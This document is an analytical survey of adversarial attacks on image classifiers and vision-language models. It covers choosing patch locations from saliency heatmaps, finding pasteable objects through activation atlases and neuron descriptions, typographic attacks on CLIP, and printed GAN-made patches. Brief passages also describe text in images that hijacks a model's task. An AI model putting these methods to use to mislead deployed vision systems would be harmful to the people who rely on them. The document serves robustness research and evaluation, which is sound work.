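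The attack's success seems to depend on the heatmap as well as on the comparison with the runner-up class. Chen and colleagues' other baseline compares the true class with its rivals through their scores, without a heatmap, and it transferred about as well as PGD. The exact form of the loss also matters. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the two heatmap totals directly instead of taking logarithms first, the attack did worse than PGD on all seven networks, though only slightly on some.

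Chen and colleagues then altered all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, using VGG19 as the surrogate and an extra technique to improve transfer. Thirteen ordinary networks misclassified more than 85% of the altered photographs, and five networks trained on attacked images misclassified more than 70%. These figures include photographs the networks would have misclassified anyway. The thirteen ordinary networks were convolutional, which matters for the idea of shared heatmaps because transformers process images differently. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, a basic attack built on ResNet-50 transferred far less well to a transformer than to another convolutional network.

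## Using heatmaps to decide where to place an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a small image region optimised to cause misclassification wherever it is placed. The patch completely replaces part of the picture, and an attacker can print it as a sticker. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made one for the class "toaster". VGG16 classified their photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

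To make a patch, the software pastes its current version into a random photograph at a random position, size and angle. It then adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the probability of the target class $c$, and repeats this with other photographs. The aim is

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,r}\big[\log P_c\big(A(p,x,\ell,r)\big)\big],$$

where $A(p,x,\ell,r)$ is photograph $x$ with patch $p$ pasted at location $\ell$ after the resizing and rotation $r$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all of these. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, worked much less well, though some other natural objects can serve as patches.

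Small patches still fail on many photographs, even though averaging over locations should produce a patch that works almost anywhere. A heatmap might help by showing where the same patch would work better.

### Covering old evidence and adding new evidence

A good location could cover evidence for the true class, or it could be one where the network gives new evidence more weight. In ResNet-50 and similar networks, there is less scope for extra weight than one might expect. These networks average the activations of the last convolutional layer over all positions before computing the logits, so each logit is a sum of contributions from the cells of a grid:

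$$z_c=b_c+\sum_{i,j}E^c_{ij},\qquad E^c_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_{ck}A^k_{ij}.$$

The gradient of the logit with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w_{ck}/Z$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM computes exactly $E^c_{ij}$ and sets the negative values to zero. Its map for the true class shows which cells to cover, but it can't show where new evidence would count for more, because all cells have the same weight at this layer. This is only an approximation, since earlier layers mix a patch with its surroundings and many transformers weight positions by image content.

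Suppose a patch covers one cell and favours the target class $t$ over the true class $y$ by $q$. It then changes the gap between their logits by

$$\Delta(z_t-z_y)=q+E^y_{ij}-E^t_{ij}.$$

The best cell for the patch is the one that contributes most to the true class relative to the target class. The table shows an invented image with four cells. Before the patch is placed, the true class, "banana", has a logit of 8 and the target, "toaster", has a logit of 2. The weak patch contributes 5 to "toaster" and the strong patch contributes 8, and neither contributes to "banana".

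| Cell | Contribution to "banana" | Contribution to "toaster" | Banana and toaster logits with the weak patch | With the strong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 3 and **7** | 3 and **10** |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 6 and **6.5** | 6 and **9.5** |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | **7.5** and 5.5 | 7.5 and **8.5** |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | **7.5** and 7 | 7.5 and **10** |

The strong patch succeeds in every cell, but the weak one succeeds only in A and B, so location should matter most for patches that barely work. Cell C, where the heatmap for "toaster" peaks, is the worst place for a toaster patch because the patch covers the little evidence for "toaster" already in the image.

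Adversarial patches can succeed without covering the object. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) trained patches that covered 2% of the image and placed them in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. Inception v3 predicted the target class 74.1% of the time, averaged over 14 target classes. The choice of target made a large difference even with the location fixed: the "baseball" patch worked on most photographs and the "volcano" patch on few.

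### How much better the best location is

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) measures the effect of location alone. Its dataset, PatchMap, records ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet's validation photographs with a ready-made patch placed at each position on a grid with two-pixel spacing, without changing the patch's content. An attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong class to a photograph that it classified correctly without the patch.

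Another method chooses the location without running the classifier. DeepLab-v3+, a separate network that outlines objects, scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to an object. The method then puts the patch where the pixels it covers have the highest total score. The table compares this position with a random one and with the best position on the grid for each photograph, all on ResNet-50.

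| Patch | Random position | On the object | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 50 pixels wide | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| "Plate", 25 pixels wide | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| "Electric guitar", 50 pixels wide | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| "Electric guitar", 25 pixels wide | 19% | 22% | 82% |

Location matters a lot by this measure, but using the object's outline to place the patch achieves only 3–16% of the possible gain. Most of the locations with the largest effect are on the object, but much of the object is not especially vulnerable. The last column is also a generous measure, because it allows thousands of attempts per photograph. Even a patch 10 pixels wide succeeded somewhere on 69–71% of photographs. A plain grey square tried in as many places would be a useful control, since a slight disturbance may be enough to change how some photographs are classified.

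Two numbers in the paper need correcting. It describes the 10-by-10-pixel patch as covering about 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%. It also gives the average gain over random placement as 8 percentage points, but its results for the larger "plate" patch on four ordinary networks average 6.5.

PatchMap's guided placement uses DeepLab-v3+ segmentation rather than a saliency map, though it is often cited alongside saliency methods. DeepLab-v3+ uses no information from the classifier under attack, and its training data had labels for only 20 kinds of object, far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The small gain from guided placement shows that covering an object helps somewhat. A heatmap from the classifier itself could do better or worse.

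### Patches trained for salient and non-salient places

Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, computed a gradient-based saliency map from the classifier, ResNet-50, for each photograph's true class. They trained some patches at the most salient point of each photograph, others at the least salient point and others at random points, and tested every kind in all three places. Their paper is mainly about semi-transparent patches, but they used opaque ones for this test.

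They did this for 100 target classes and reported results for the 15 easiest, 15 in the middle and the 15 hardest. The table gives the share of images that the network assigned to the target class in the middle and hardest groups.

| Training location | Middle targets, most salient point | Middle targets, random point | Middle targets, least salient point | Hardest targets, most salient point | Hardest targets, random point | Hardest targets, least salient point |
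|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 47.5% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% | 42.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | **88.5%** | 25.6% | 18.8% | **49.7%** |

Fendley and colleagues concluded that salient locations give only a slight, statistically insignificant gain, and that an attacker loses little by ignoring saliency. This fits the easiest targets, where patches trained at random points scored 96.0% at the most salient point and 94.8% at a random one. But the gain was 5.6 points for the middle targets and 7.8 for the hardest. These gains are similar to PatchMap's, although success varied widely among the hardest targets. The pattern also matches the four-cell example, in which location matters more for a weaker patch.

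Patches trained for and placed at the least salient points did about as well as patches trained for and placed at the most salient points. This casts doubt on the idea that a patch needs an important location. Matching the training location to the test location made more difference than saliency did.

### Very large gains from Grad-CAM placement

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, report something quite different. They train a network called a generator to turn a starting image into a realistic-looking patch for a chosen class. For each photograph, they compute a Grad-CAM heatmap on a surrogate ResNet-50 and centre the patch on its peak. These are their success rates on ImageNet with a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image:

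| Victim | Centre | Random position | Grad-CAM peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 29.5% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 97.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.0% | 22.3% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 65.9% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Swin-B/16 | 67.8% | 6.7% | 99.3% |

Placing the patch with Grad-CAM seems to raise its success rate on ResNet-50 from almost zero to almost 100%. The surrogate and the victim have the same design in that row, so it is weak evidence about attackers who don't know the victim's design. The other rows are better evidence, and heatmap placement works better in all of them except ViT-B/32.

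Oddly, though, the training procedure uses the heatmap for the target class rather than the true class, which means choosing cell C in the four-cell example. The approximation behind that example leaves out a lot, but it gives no reason to expect a gain of 93 points for ResNet-50.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the papers define success differently. PatchMap counts any changed answer, which a patch can cause just by hiding the object. Fendley and colleagues required the target class. Kazoom and colleagues also require it in their main text, but their appendix counts any wrong label. The stricter definition fits Kazoom and colleagues' low figures better. In PatchMap, a ready-made patch 25 pixels wide changed 19% of ResNet-50's correct answers when placed at random, so it would be surprising if a larger, purpose-made patch caused errors of any kind on only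 5%.

The studies also differ in whether the patch stays the same when its location changes. Karmon and colleagues found that a patch optimised for one spot in one photograph stopped working when they shifted it by a single pixel. *TAPDreamer* (2026) reports the same dependence in models that control robots. Patches optimised separately for each of four positions in the camera image reduced the robot's task success to zero. When the researchers moved the upper-left patch to the other three positions without retraining it, the robot still succeeded 93.5–95% of the time. A patch may therefore perform badly in a new place because it was optimised for a different one, even if the new place is just as vulnerable.

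Changing a patch's location can make it more effective even when its content and size stay the same. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), also about robots, compared a position tied to the object with three positions on the table, keeping each patch's content and size fixed. The object position lowered task success by 24.5–44.5 percentage points more than the most effective table position. This gain may be so much larger than PatchMap's because a robot, unlike an image classifier, has to keep looking at the object it is handling.

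Kazoom and colleagues trained their patches at the Grad-CAM peak, and they don't say whether they trained others for the centre and for random positions. If they used the same patches everywhere, Grad-CAM placement had the advantage of matching the training location, which mattered more than saliency in Fendley and colleagues' test. But Kazoom and colleagues also report how often a classifier assigns the patch to the target class when shown the patch alone. For the 32-pixel patches on ResNet-50, this was 94% with Grad-CAM placement, 2% with random placement and zero with central placement. A patch shown alone has no location in a photograph, so if the measure is defined this way, the patches themselves must have differed. The comparison of 98% with 5% is then partly between patches that a classifier usually recognises as the target class and patches that it rarely or never does. The appendix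 defines this measure, too, in a second way, as the share of patched photographs assigned to the target class, and under that definition the figures don't show that the patches differed.

Other results are also hard to attribute to location. Doubling the patch's width should not make it less effective, but on DenseNet-121 it lowered the success rate from 91.5% to 79.7% at the centre and from 29.5% to 14.6% at random positions. The appendix also contradicts the main results. For ViT-B/16 with a 64-pixel patch, the main table gives 87.9% for random placement and nearly 100% for Grad-CAM. The appendix appears to report the same experiment, with identical clean accuracy and Grad-CAM results, but gives 97.9% for random placement, which reduces the gain from the heatmap from 12 points to 2. These problems make the very large gains weak evidence that saliency finds good locations.

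### The exception for ViT-B/32

The ViT-B/32 result may have more to do with the transformer's grid than with saliency. The model cuts the image into tiles 32 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel patch at the centre of a 224-pixel image covers the middle tile exactly. A patch placed elsewhere can straddle several tiles without filling any. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that a patch made for DeiT, a similar transformer, lost much of its effect when moved by one pixel but remained highly effective when moved to line up with another tile.

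The exception disappears with 64-pixel patches, which always fill at least one tile. At that size, Grad-CAM placement succeeded 99.9% of the time and central placement 83.9%. Still, nobody has tested this explanation on Kazoom and colleagues' patches. ResNet-50's heatmap cells are as wide as the tiles, so a patch centred on a cell might have been only one pixel out of line with the tile grid. The random-placement results for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 are also identical to two decimal places on both measures, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

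### Searching for the location directly

An attacker with the model's weights can test patch locations directly instead of predicting them from a heatmap. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, optimised a separate patch at each of 365 positions in every photograph, then further optimised the most promising fifth. The patches were 16 pixels wide and covered 0.5% of the image. After the attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 1.2% of 1,000 photographs correctly, and DeiT-S classified none correctly. Their settings imply about 42,000 gradient steps per photograph, so a heatmap that ruled out most positions would save a lot of computation.

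Croce and Hein also mapped the attack's strength at each position. For networks trained on attacked images, the strongest positions coincided with features of the class, and the map looked rather like a saliency map. For ordinary networks it did not. Croce and Hein judged this by eye from example maps and didn't measure the agreement, but it is a reason to doubt that a heatmap would reliably show the best location for a patch on an ordinary classifier.

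A search that takes less compute moves the patch during training. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) tried shifting the patch by two pixels in each direction at every step and kept the shift that raised the loss most. They ran each attack 33 times per image and counted an image as misclassified if any attempt worked. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the misclassification rate was 100% both with the search and with random starting positions without a search. On German traffic signs, it was 98.8% with the search, 95.4% with random positions and only 12.5% with one fixed position near a corner. Trying several random positions worked almost as well as searching, so it is a demanding baseline for any heatmap. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) points out that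 a search using small shifts may never reach a better place further away, because a pattern made for one position tends to suit the area nearby.

A middle option is to choose the location by occlusion. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that describe infrared images, slides a plain grey square along the image's border to find where it most reduces the image's match with the correct description, then optimises the patch there. The grey square contains no evidence for another class, so this test measures only the effect of covering part of the image. Kazoom and colleagues could have used a similar test to separate the value of a location from the quality of the patch.

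### Using the heatmap to hide the patch

For large patches, location can improve the success rate only slightly. Dutta and Zhang (2025) use Grad-CAM in *IAP* mainly to make patches harder to see. They divide the heatmap for the true class by an estimate of how easily people notice changes at each pixel, then choose the window with the highest total. This favours regions that the network relies on and that have enough texture to hide a change. With patches covering 14% of the image and "toaster" as the target, their attack on ResNet-50 succeeded on 99.5% of photographs. Without a heatmap, Brown and colleagues' method reached 99.1% and Karmon and colleagues' reached 100%, but their patches were obvious.

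In a test, 28 people correctly picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs with the new patches, compared with 94.5% for patches made by PGD, which was limited to changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. Dutta and Zhang attribute most of the invisibility to a rule that changes a pixel's brightness while preserving its basic colour, rather than to the choice of location.

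## Reading a network's features to choose an object to paste in

An attacker who wants to paste a natural object into a photograph needs to know which objects the network treats as evidence for the target class. The useful objects are often ones that no person would connect with that class. Researchers have found them by studying what a network's internal features respond to across many photographs, then testing objects by hand.

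### Building an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues worked this way in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Their atlas shows the features of one layer of InceptionV1 in a single picture, which they built in five steps:

1. They ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the network. For each photograph, they picked one position in the layer at random and recorded how strongly every neuron fired there, which might give a list of 512 numbers.
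2. They laid out the million lists in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that puts similar lists close together.
3. They drew a grid over the layout and averaged the lists inside each cell.
4. They synthesised a small picture, or icon, for each average.
5. They labelled each cell with the class it most supports, using activation times gradient averaged over the cell.

Each icon is a feature visualisation whose activations $h$ should resemble the cell's average $v$. The plain product $h\cdot v$ can grow just because the neurons fire harder, so the researchers used a formula that gives more weight to the pattern of firing:

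$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}} .$$

A feature's class label only roughly indicates its effect, which depends on what surrounds the feature in the photograph. In early layers the labels are close to arbitrary, because a simple texture supports no class in particular. In a middle layer, the features that support "fireboat" include windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network needs the water to distinguish the two classes.

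### Comparing two classes

To find an attack, Carter and colleagues compared two related classes, such as "grey whale" and "great white shark". They kept the activations that contribute strongly to either class and arranged the icons from left to right by the difference between the two contributions:

$$h\cdot\nabla_h z_t-h\cdot\nabla_h z_y ,$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the original one. A person then looks through the icons at the target's end for something that doesn't belong there.

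A stricter comparison would keep only the activations that support one of the two classes more than any other class. That would throw out the best candidates, because a feature that looks like a baseball supports "baseball" more than it supports any fish.

One icon at the shark end seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the classification became "baseball".

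They found a similar overlap when they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver". An icon on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and it strongly supported "steam locomotive". They suspected that the network was using its locomotive features to detect air tanks. Adding something that resembled the icon to a snorkel photograph had much the same effect as the baseball.

The third comparison, between "frying pan" and "wok", showed noodles on the wok side. Noodles don't look like a wok, but the training photographs probably showed them in woks more often than in frying pans. Pasting in noodles lowered the score for the original class less than the other attacks did. The researchers had expected this because the noodle icons were nearer the middle of the comparison.

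### The size of the pasted object

Simple arithmetic can reproduce the change from whale to shark to baseball. Suppose, as an approximation, that a network averages its evidence over the whole image. The original photograph gives "grey whale" a logit of 9, "great white shark" 7 and "baseball" 0. An image filled with baseball would give them 0, 12 and 20. If the ball covers a share $s$ of the photograph, each logit is $(1-s)$ times its value for the original photograph plus $s$ times its value for the baseball image.

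| Share covered by the ball | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **9.0** | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | **8.1** | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | **8.0** | 4.0 |
| 40% | 5.4 | **9.0** | 8.0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 9.5 | **10.0** |

In this invented example, the attack works when the ball covers between about 14% and 47% of the image. It works only because the logit for "great white shark" was already close to the logit for "grey whale". If it had started at 2 instead of 7, "baseball" would have overtaken "grey whale" before "great white shark" could. This is a good reason to attack pairs of related classes. It also suggests that the method is less suited to unrelated classes, such as making the classifier label a whale as a toaster, which an optimised patch can attempt from almost any starting photograph.

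### How often the pasted objects worked

Carter and colleagues tested ten pasted objects for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The objects changed the classifier's answer to the target class in about 2 in 5 photographs. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers used the most effective size and counted the best of the four corners. Part of that rise may come from having more attempts per photograph.

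They also compared each object with a patch of random noise, to check that the attack did more than hide the original object. The noise patch is a fair control for covering, but it doesn't measure how much the atlas helped. To measure that, they would have had to paste in natural objects chosen at random, or guessed by a person who hadn't seen the atlas.

The success rates also don't describe a typical pair of classes. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that many comparisons reveal no usable object and that many icons have little or no effect when tried. They tested only one network and found optimised adversarial patches far more reliable. The atlas depends on the photographs sampled and the settings of the layout algorithm, and it can take hours to compute. Carter and colleagues thought a systematic search would need a different method, and later researchers automated the search.

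### Describing neurons with logical formulas

With an atlas, a person has to decide what each icon shows. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead described each neuron with a written formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. It was trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene, such as "corridor" or "swimming hole".

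The method needs a second set of photographs in which people have outlined and named the contents. Mu and Andreas used one with 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts, colours and whole scenes. They counted a neuron as firing only where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then scored each concept by its overlap with those places, a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels where the neuron fires and the concept is present}}{\text{pixels where the neuron fires or the concept is present, or both}} .$$

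Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels, and 60 of them lie in a 400-pixel area of water. The IoU for "water" is $60/440=0.14$. If 150 of the water pixels are not blue and the neuron fires on 58 of those, the IoU for "water AND NOT blue" is $58/192=0.30$. The longer formula describes the neuron better because it excludes the blue water, where the neuron fires on only 2 pixels.

Trying every possible formula would take too long, so the search keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends them by one concept, using AND, OR and NOT. One neuron had the single-word label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula described it as detecting sports fields in general, except football fields, and raised the IoU to 0.17.

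On average, formulas of ten concepts raised the IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still low. A neuron that fires on only part of a large object will score badly even if the description is right, but this doesn't fully explain the low scores. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, repeated the method with formulas of three concepts. On average, only 15% of the area where a neuron fired strongly lay on the thing its formula described.

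### From a formula to an altered scene

After this layer, the network only converts the neurons' activations into class scores, so each neuron has a known weight for each class. To attack a class, Mu and Andreas listed the neurons with the largest weights for it and looked for one whose formula contained something out of place. About 31% of the 128 neurons they inspected by hand responded to at least some unrelated things. They called their attacks "copy-paste" adversarial examples.

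| Original scene | Change | New answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming hole | Make the water blue | Grotto | Also worked on several other networks |
| Corridor | Add an igloo | Clean room | Worked at many sizes and positions, but not across networks |
| Street | Add a cradle | Fire escape | Depended more on size and position |
| Forest path | Add laundry machines | Viaduct | Sometimes gave "aqueduct" instead |

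The igloo attack uses a neuron that supports "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. The cradle attack fits a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpreted as a detector of vertical rails. The blue-water attack removes evidence for a swimming hole rather than adding evidence for a grotto, because the neuron it uses responds to water that isn't blue.

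Mu and Andreas tried the altered images on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, three other convolutional networks trained on the same scenes. Some of the attacks caused the same error in all of them, which they took as a sign of bias in the training data. An attacker without access to the victim's weights would want attacks that transfer like this, but the formula doesn't indicate which ones will. The igloo and the blue water both came from reading the features of the same ResNet-18.

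These results are demonstrations on chosen photographs. Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted objects and found that very small ones generally failed, but they didn't measure a success rate over many scenes. The examples also don't prove that the chosen neuron caused the error. A direct test would be to switch off that neuron and paste in the igloo again. If the classifier's answer still changed, other neurons must have been enough to cause it. Mu and Andreas warned against treating the descriptions as causal proof.

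### Responses that the formulas miss

The formulas cover only a neuron's strongest responses. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a formula for each range. One neuron's formulas included windmills in one range and closets or amusement parks in others. They judged, admittedly subjectively, that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated things across the full range.

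The weaker activations also affect the network's predictions. Removing the activations that Mu and Andreas's method describes changed 12.9% of predictions, while removing those in any one of the five ranges changed between 9.7% and 13.8%. An attacker who reads only the standard formula may therefore overlook some usable objects. Some of the overlooked objects would probably make poor attacks, though, because an object that activates a neuron weakly adds less to the target's logit.

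### Descriptions in plain language

The formulas can also use only concepts labelled in the reference photographs, so if nobody has labelled igloos, no formula can mention them. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* with MILAN, a system that writes a short phrase for each neuron. They collected three human descriptions of what each of 20,000 neurons in seven networks responded to, then trained a captioning model on those descriptions.

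For a new neuron, MILAN takes the 15 photographs that activate it most and marks the regions where it fires. If $E$ is this set of regions, the system looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-0.2\,\log p(d) .$$

The first term favours phrases that a person would probably use for these regions. The second penalises phrases that people use for many different neurons. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.15 and 0.0001. Using natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.15 and "grass near animals" scores −0.06, so the more specific phrase scores higher even though it fits the regions slightly less well.

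MILAN's phrases were closer in meaning to human descriptions than Mu and Andreas's formulas were, scoring 0.31–0.38 on four networks compared with 0.01–0.03. The formulas are at a disadvantage in this comparison because people don't write descriptions as strings of ANDs and ORs. Single-word labels scored 0.21–0.25. MILAN also depends on its own collection of human descriptions, which limits its use for other tasks, according to *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such methods.

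MILAN sometimes makes mistakes that would hinder an attacker. One neuron responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. The description was a reasonable summary, but it omitted the object that someone might paste in to get an image misclassified as a dog. MILAN also described a neuron that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as detecting "noodle dishes".

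Hernandez and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to very different things by measuring how far apart in meaning the words in each neuron's description were. They repeated Mu and Andreas's robustness tests with these neurons and reached similar conclusions. Removing these neurons lowered the network's ordinary accuracy much less than removing random ones, so the features an attacker can exploit may not be the ones that matter most for accuracy.

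### Written labels that fool CLIP

Some networks respond to an object's written name as well as its appearance, so an attacker can paste in a word instead of an object. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learned from images and captions collected from the internet. One part of the model turns an image into a list of numbers $u$, and another turns a piece of text into a list $t_c$. Training makes the lists similar when the image and text belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the name of each class and chooses the one with the highest

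$$\frac{u\cdot t_c}{\|u\|\,\|t_c\|} .$$

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in the image part of CLIP using feature visualisations, the photographs that activated them most, and images of English words. One neuron responded to spiders, Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". OpenAI's accompanying article, *multimodal neurons*, describes another that responded to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

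Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with proposing the attacks. To choose words, they looked for neurons that responded to particular text and searched ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked as attacks.

They wrote each word at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifier was a linear model that used CLIP's features to assign each photograph to an ImageNet class. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class.

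| Written text | Target class | How the researchers found it | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Neuron | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Search of class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Neuron | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Neuron | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 40% for the objects pasted into photographs to fool InceptionV1. Looking at neurons produced words such as "trash" and "meow", which a search of class names could not find because they are not classes. But searching class names also produced effective attacks, without any explanation of the model. An attacker who already knows about the weakness needs neither method and can write the wrong name on a piece of paper.

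An ordinary classifier can also learn to rely on written labels if its training photographs contain them, although Goh and colleagues thought the attack would work only on models with neurons that respond to both words and pictures. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes after writing the correct class name in the corner of half the photographs. The model classified 69.9% of photographs correctly without misleading labels, but only 58.8% when each photograph had a randomly chosen class name in the corner.

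They then used MILAN to find neurons whose descriptions mentioned text, words or letters, and found 300 among the 1,024 examined. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the mislabelled photographs by 4.9 percentage points, or by 3.1 points if the researchers didn't use such photographs to decide how many to delete. Deleting neurons chosen without regard to their descriptions raised accuracy by less than 1 point. This is better causal evidence than the copy-paste examples, because the researchers changed the neurons themselves and measured the effect. However, those 13 neurons accounted for less than half of the damage.

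### Written labels in 2025 and 2026

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on 99 CLIP-type models and on newer models that answer questions about images. They photographed objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. The 1,162 images covered 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For comparison, they made a second version of each image with the writing covered in the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

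Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across the 99 models. The next table lists results for some of these models and several of the question-answering models.

| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
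| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP model chose the word on the note about two times in three. This figure isn't comparable with Goh and colleagues' success rates, because the model was given only two options here, the correct answer and the word on the note.

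A LLaVA model's accuracy depends on more than its image component. All the LLaVA models process images with the CLIP model in the first row, but the one with the largest language model was right 84.9% of the time with the word visible. The CLIP model must therefore still pass on enough information to identify most of the objects. Training data also affects accuracy with the word visible, which ranged from 68% to 92% among CLIP-type models with the same design.

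The question-answering models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. GPT-4o lost under 3 points, which suggests that a sticky note was already a weak attack on the best systems. However, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) finds that irrelevant text still distorts the output of CLIP models, which many newer systems still use to process images. Its method locates the components most responsible and alters them without retraining, which substantially improved the accuracy of several recent question-answering systems on images with misleading text.

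Attackers have also begun to use more than a single wrong name. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of these attacks on household robots, describes SceneTAP, which uses a language model to choose the words and where to put them. The text fits naturally into the scene, and it has fooled advanced models in both physical settings and edited images. *QuISE* (2026) describes attacks that use instructions instead of labels, so that text in an image replaces the user's task.

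## Automating the search for objects that cause errors

With a feature atlas or a neuron description, the attacker still has to guess which object to paste in. Another approach is to optimise a patch that causes the intended error, then look for a natural object that resembles the patch. At first, a person had to recognise the object. A year later, researchers automated this step by searching a large collection of photographs.

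### Drawing a patch with an image generator

People can recognise little in an ordinary adversarial patch, because optimising pixels directly tends to produce fine, noisy patterns. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) therefore generated the patch with BigGAN, a network that produces realistic pictures. Their attack adds a change $\delta$ to the activations of one of BigGAN's layers and optimises $\delta$ instead of the pixels. The resulting patch $p_\delta$ consists of shapes and textures that the generator learned from photographs.

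The basic attack has the same aim as Brown and colleagues' toaster patch, to raise the probability of the target class $t$ on average over many photographs $x$, locations $\ell$ and distortions $r$. It adds one penalty. If $a$ is a photograph with the patch pasted in, the attack looks for

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,r}\big[-\log P_t(a)+\lambda_1\,TV(a)\big].$$

$TV$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine noise.

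A patch could also succeed by depicting the target class, which would reveal nothing unexpected about the classifier. To discourage this, Casper and colleagues could add three "disguise" terms:

$$\lambda_2 L_{\text{fake}}(p_\delta)+\lambda_3 H\big(P'(p_\delta)\big)+\lambda_4\log P'_t(p_\delta).$$

$L_{\text{fake}}$ is high when a network trained to detect generated pictures classifies the patch as generated. $P'$ is the set of probabilities an auxiliary classifier outputs for the patch alone. Their entropy $H$ is low when most of the probability is on one class, and the last term is low when that class is not the target. Together the terms favour a realistic picture of something other than the target, and the optimisation determines what that is. The disguise isn't perfect. For example, a patch with the target "pufferfish" looked like a crane, but its colours and patterning also resembled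 a pufferfish.

These patches keep some of their effect when printed. Casper and colleagues made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten that had worked best on a computer, and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a toaster. Over the 90 photographs, ResNet-50 gave the target class a mean probability of 0.312. The effect varied greatly between photographs (the standard deviation was 0.318), and the mean doesn't show how often ResNet-50 ranked the target class first. A typical patch would presumably have done worse than these ten.

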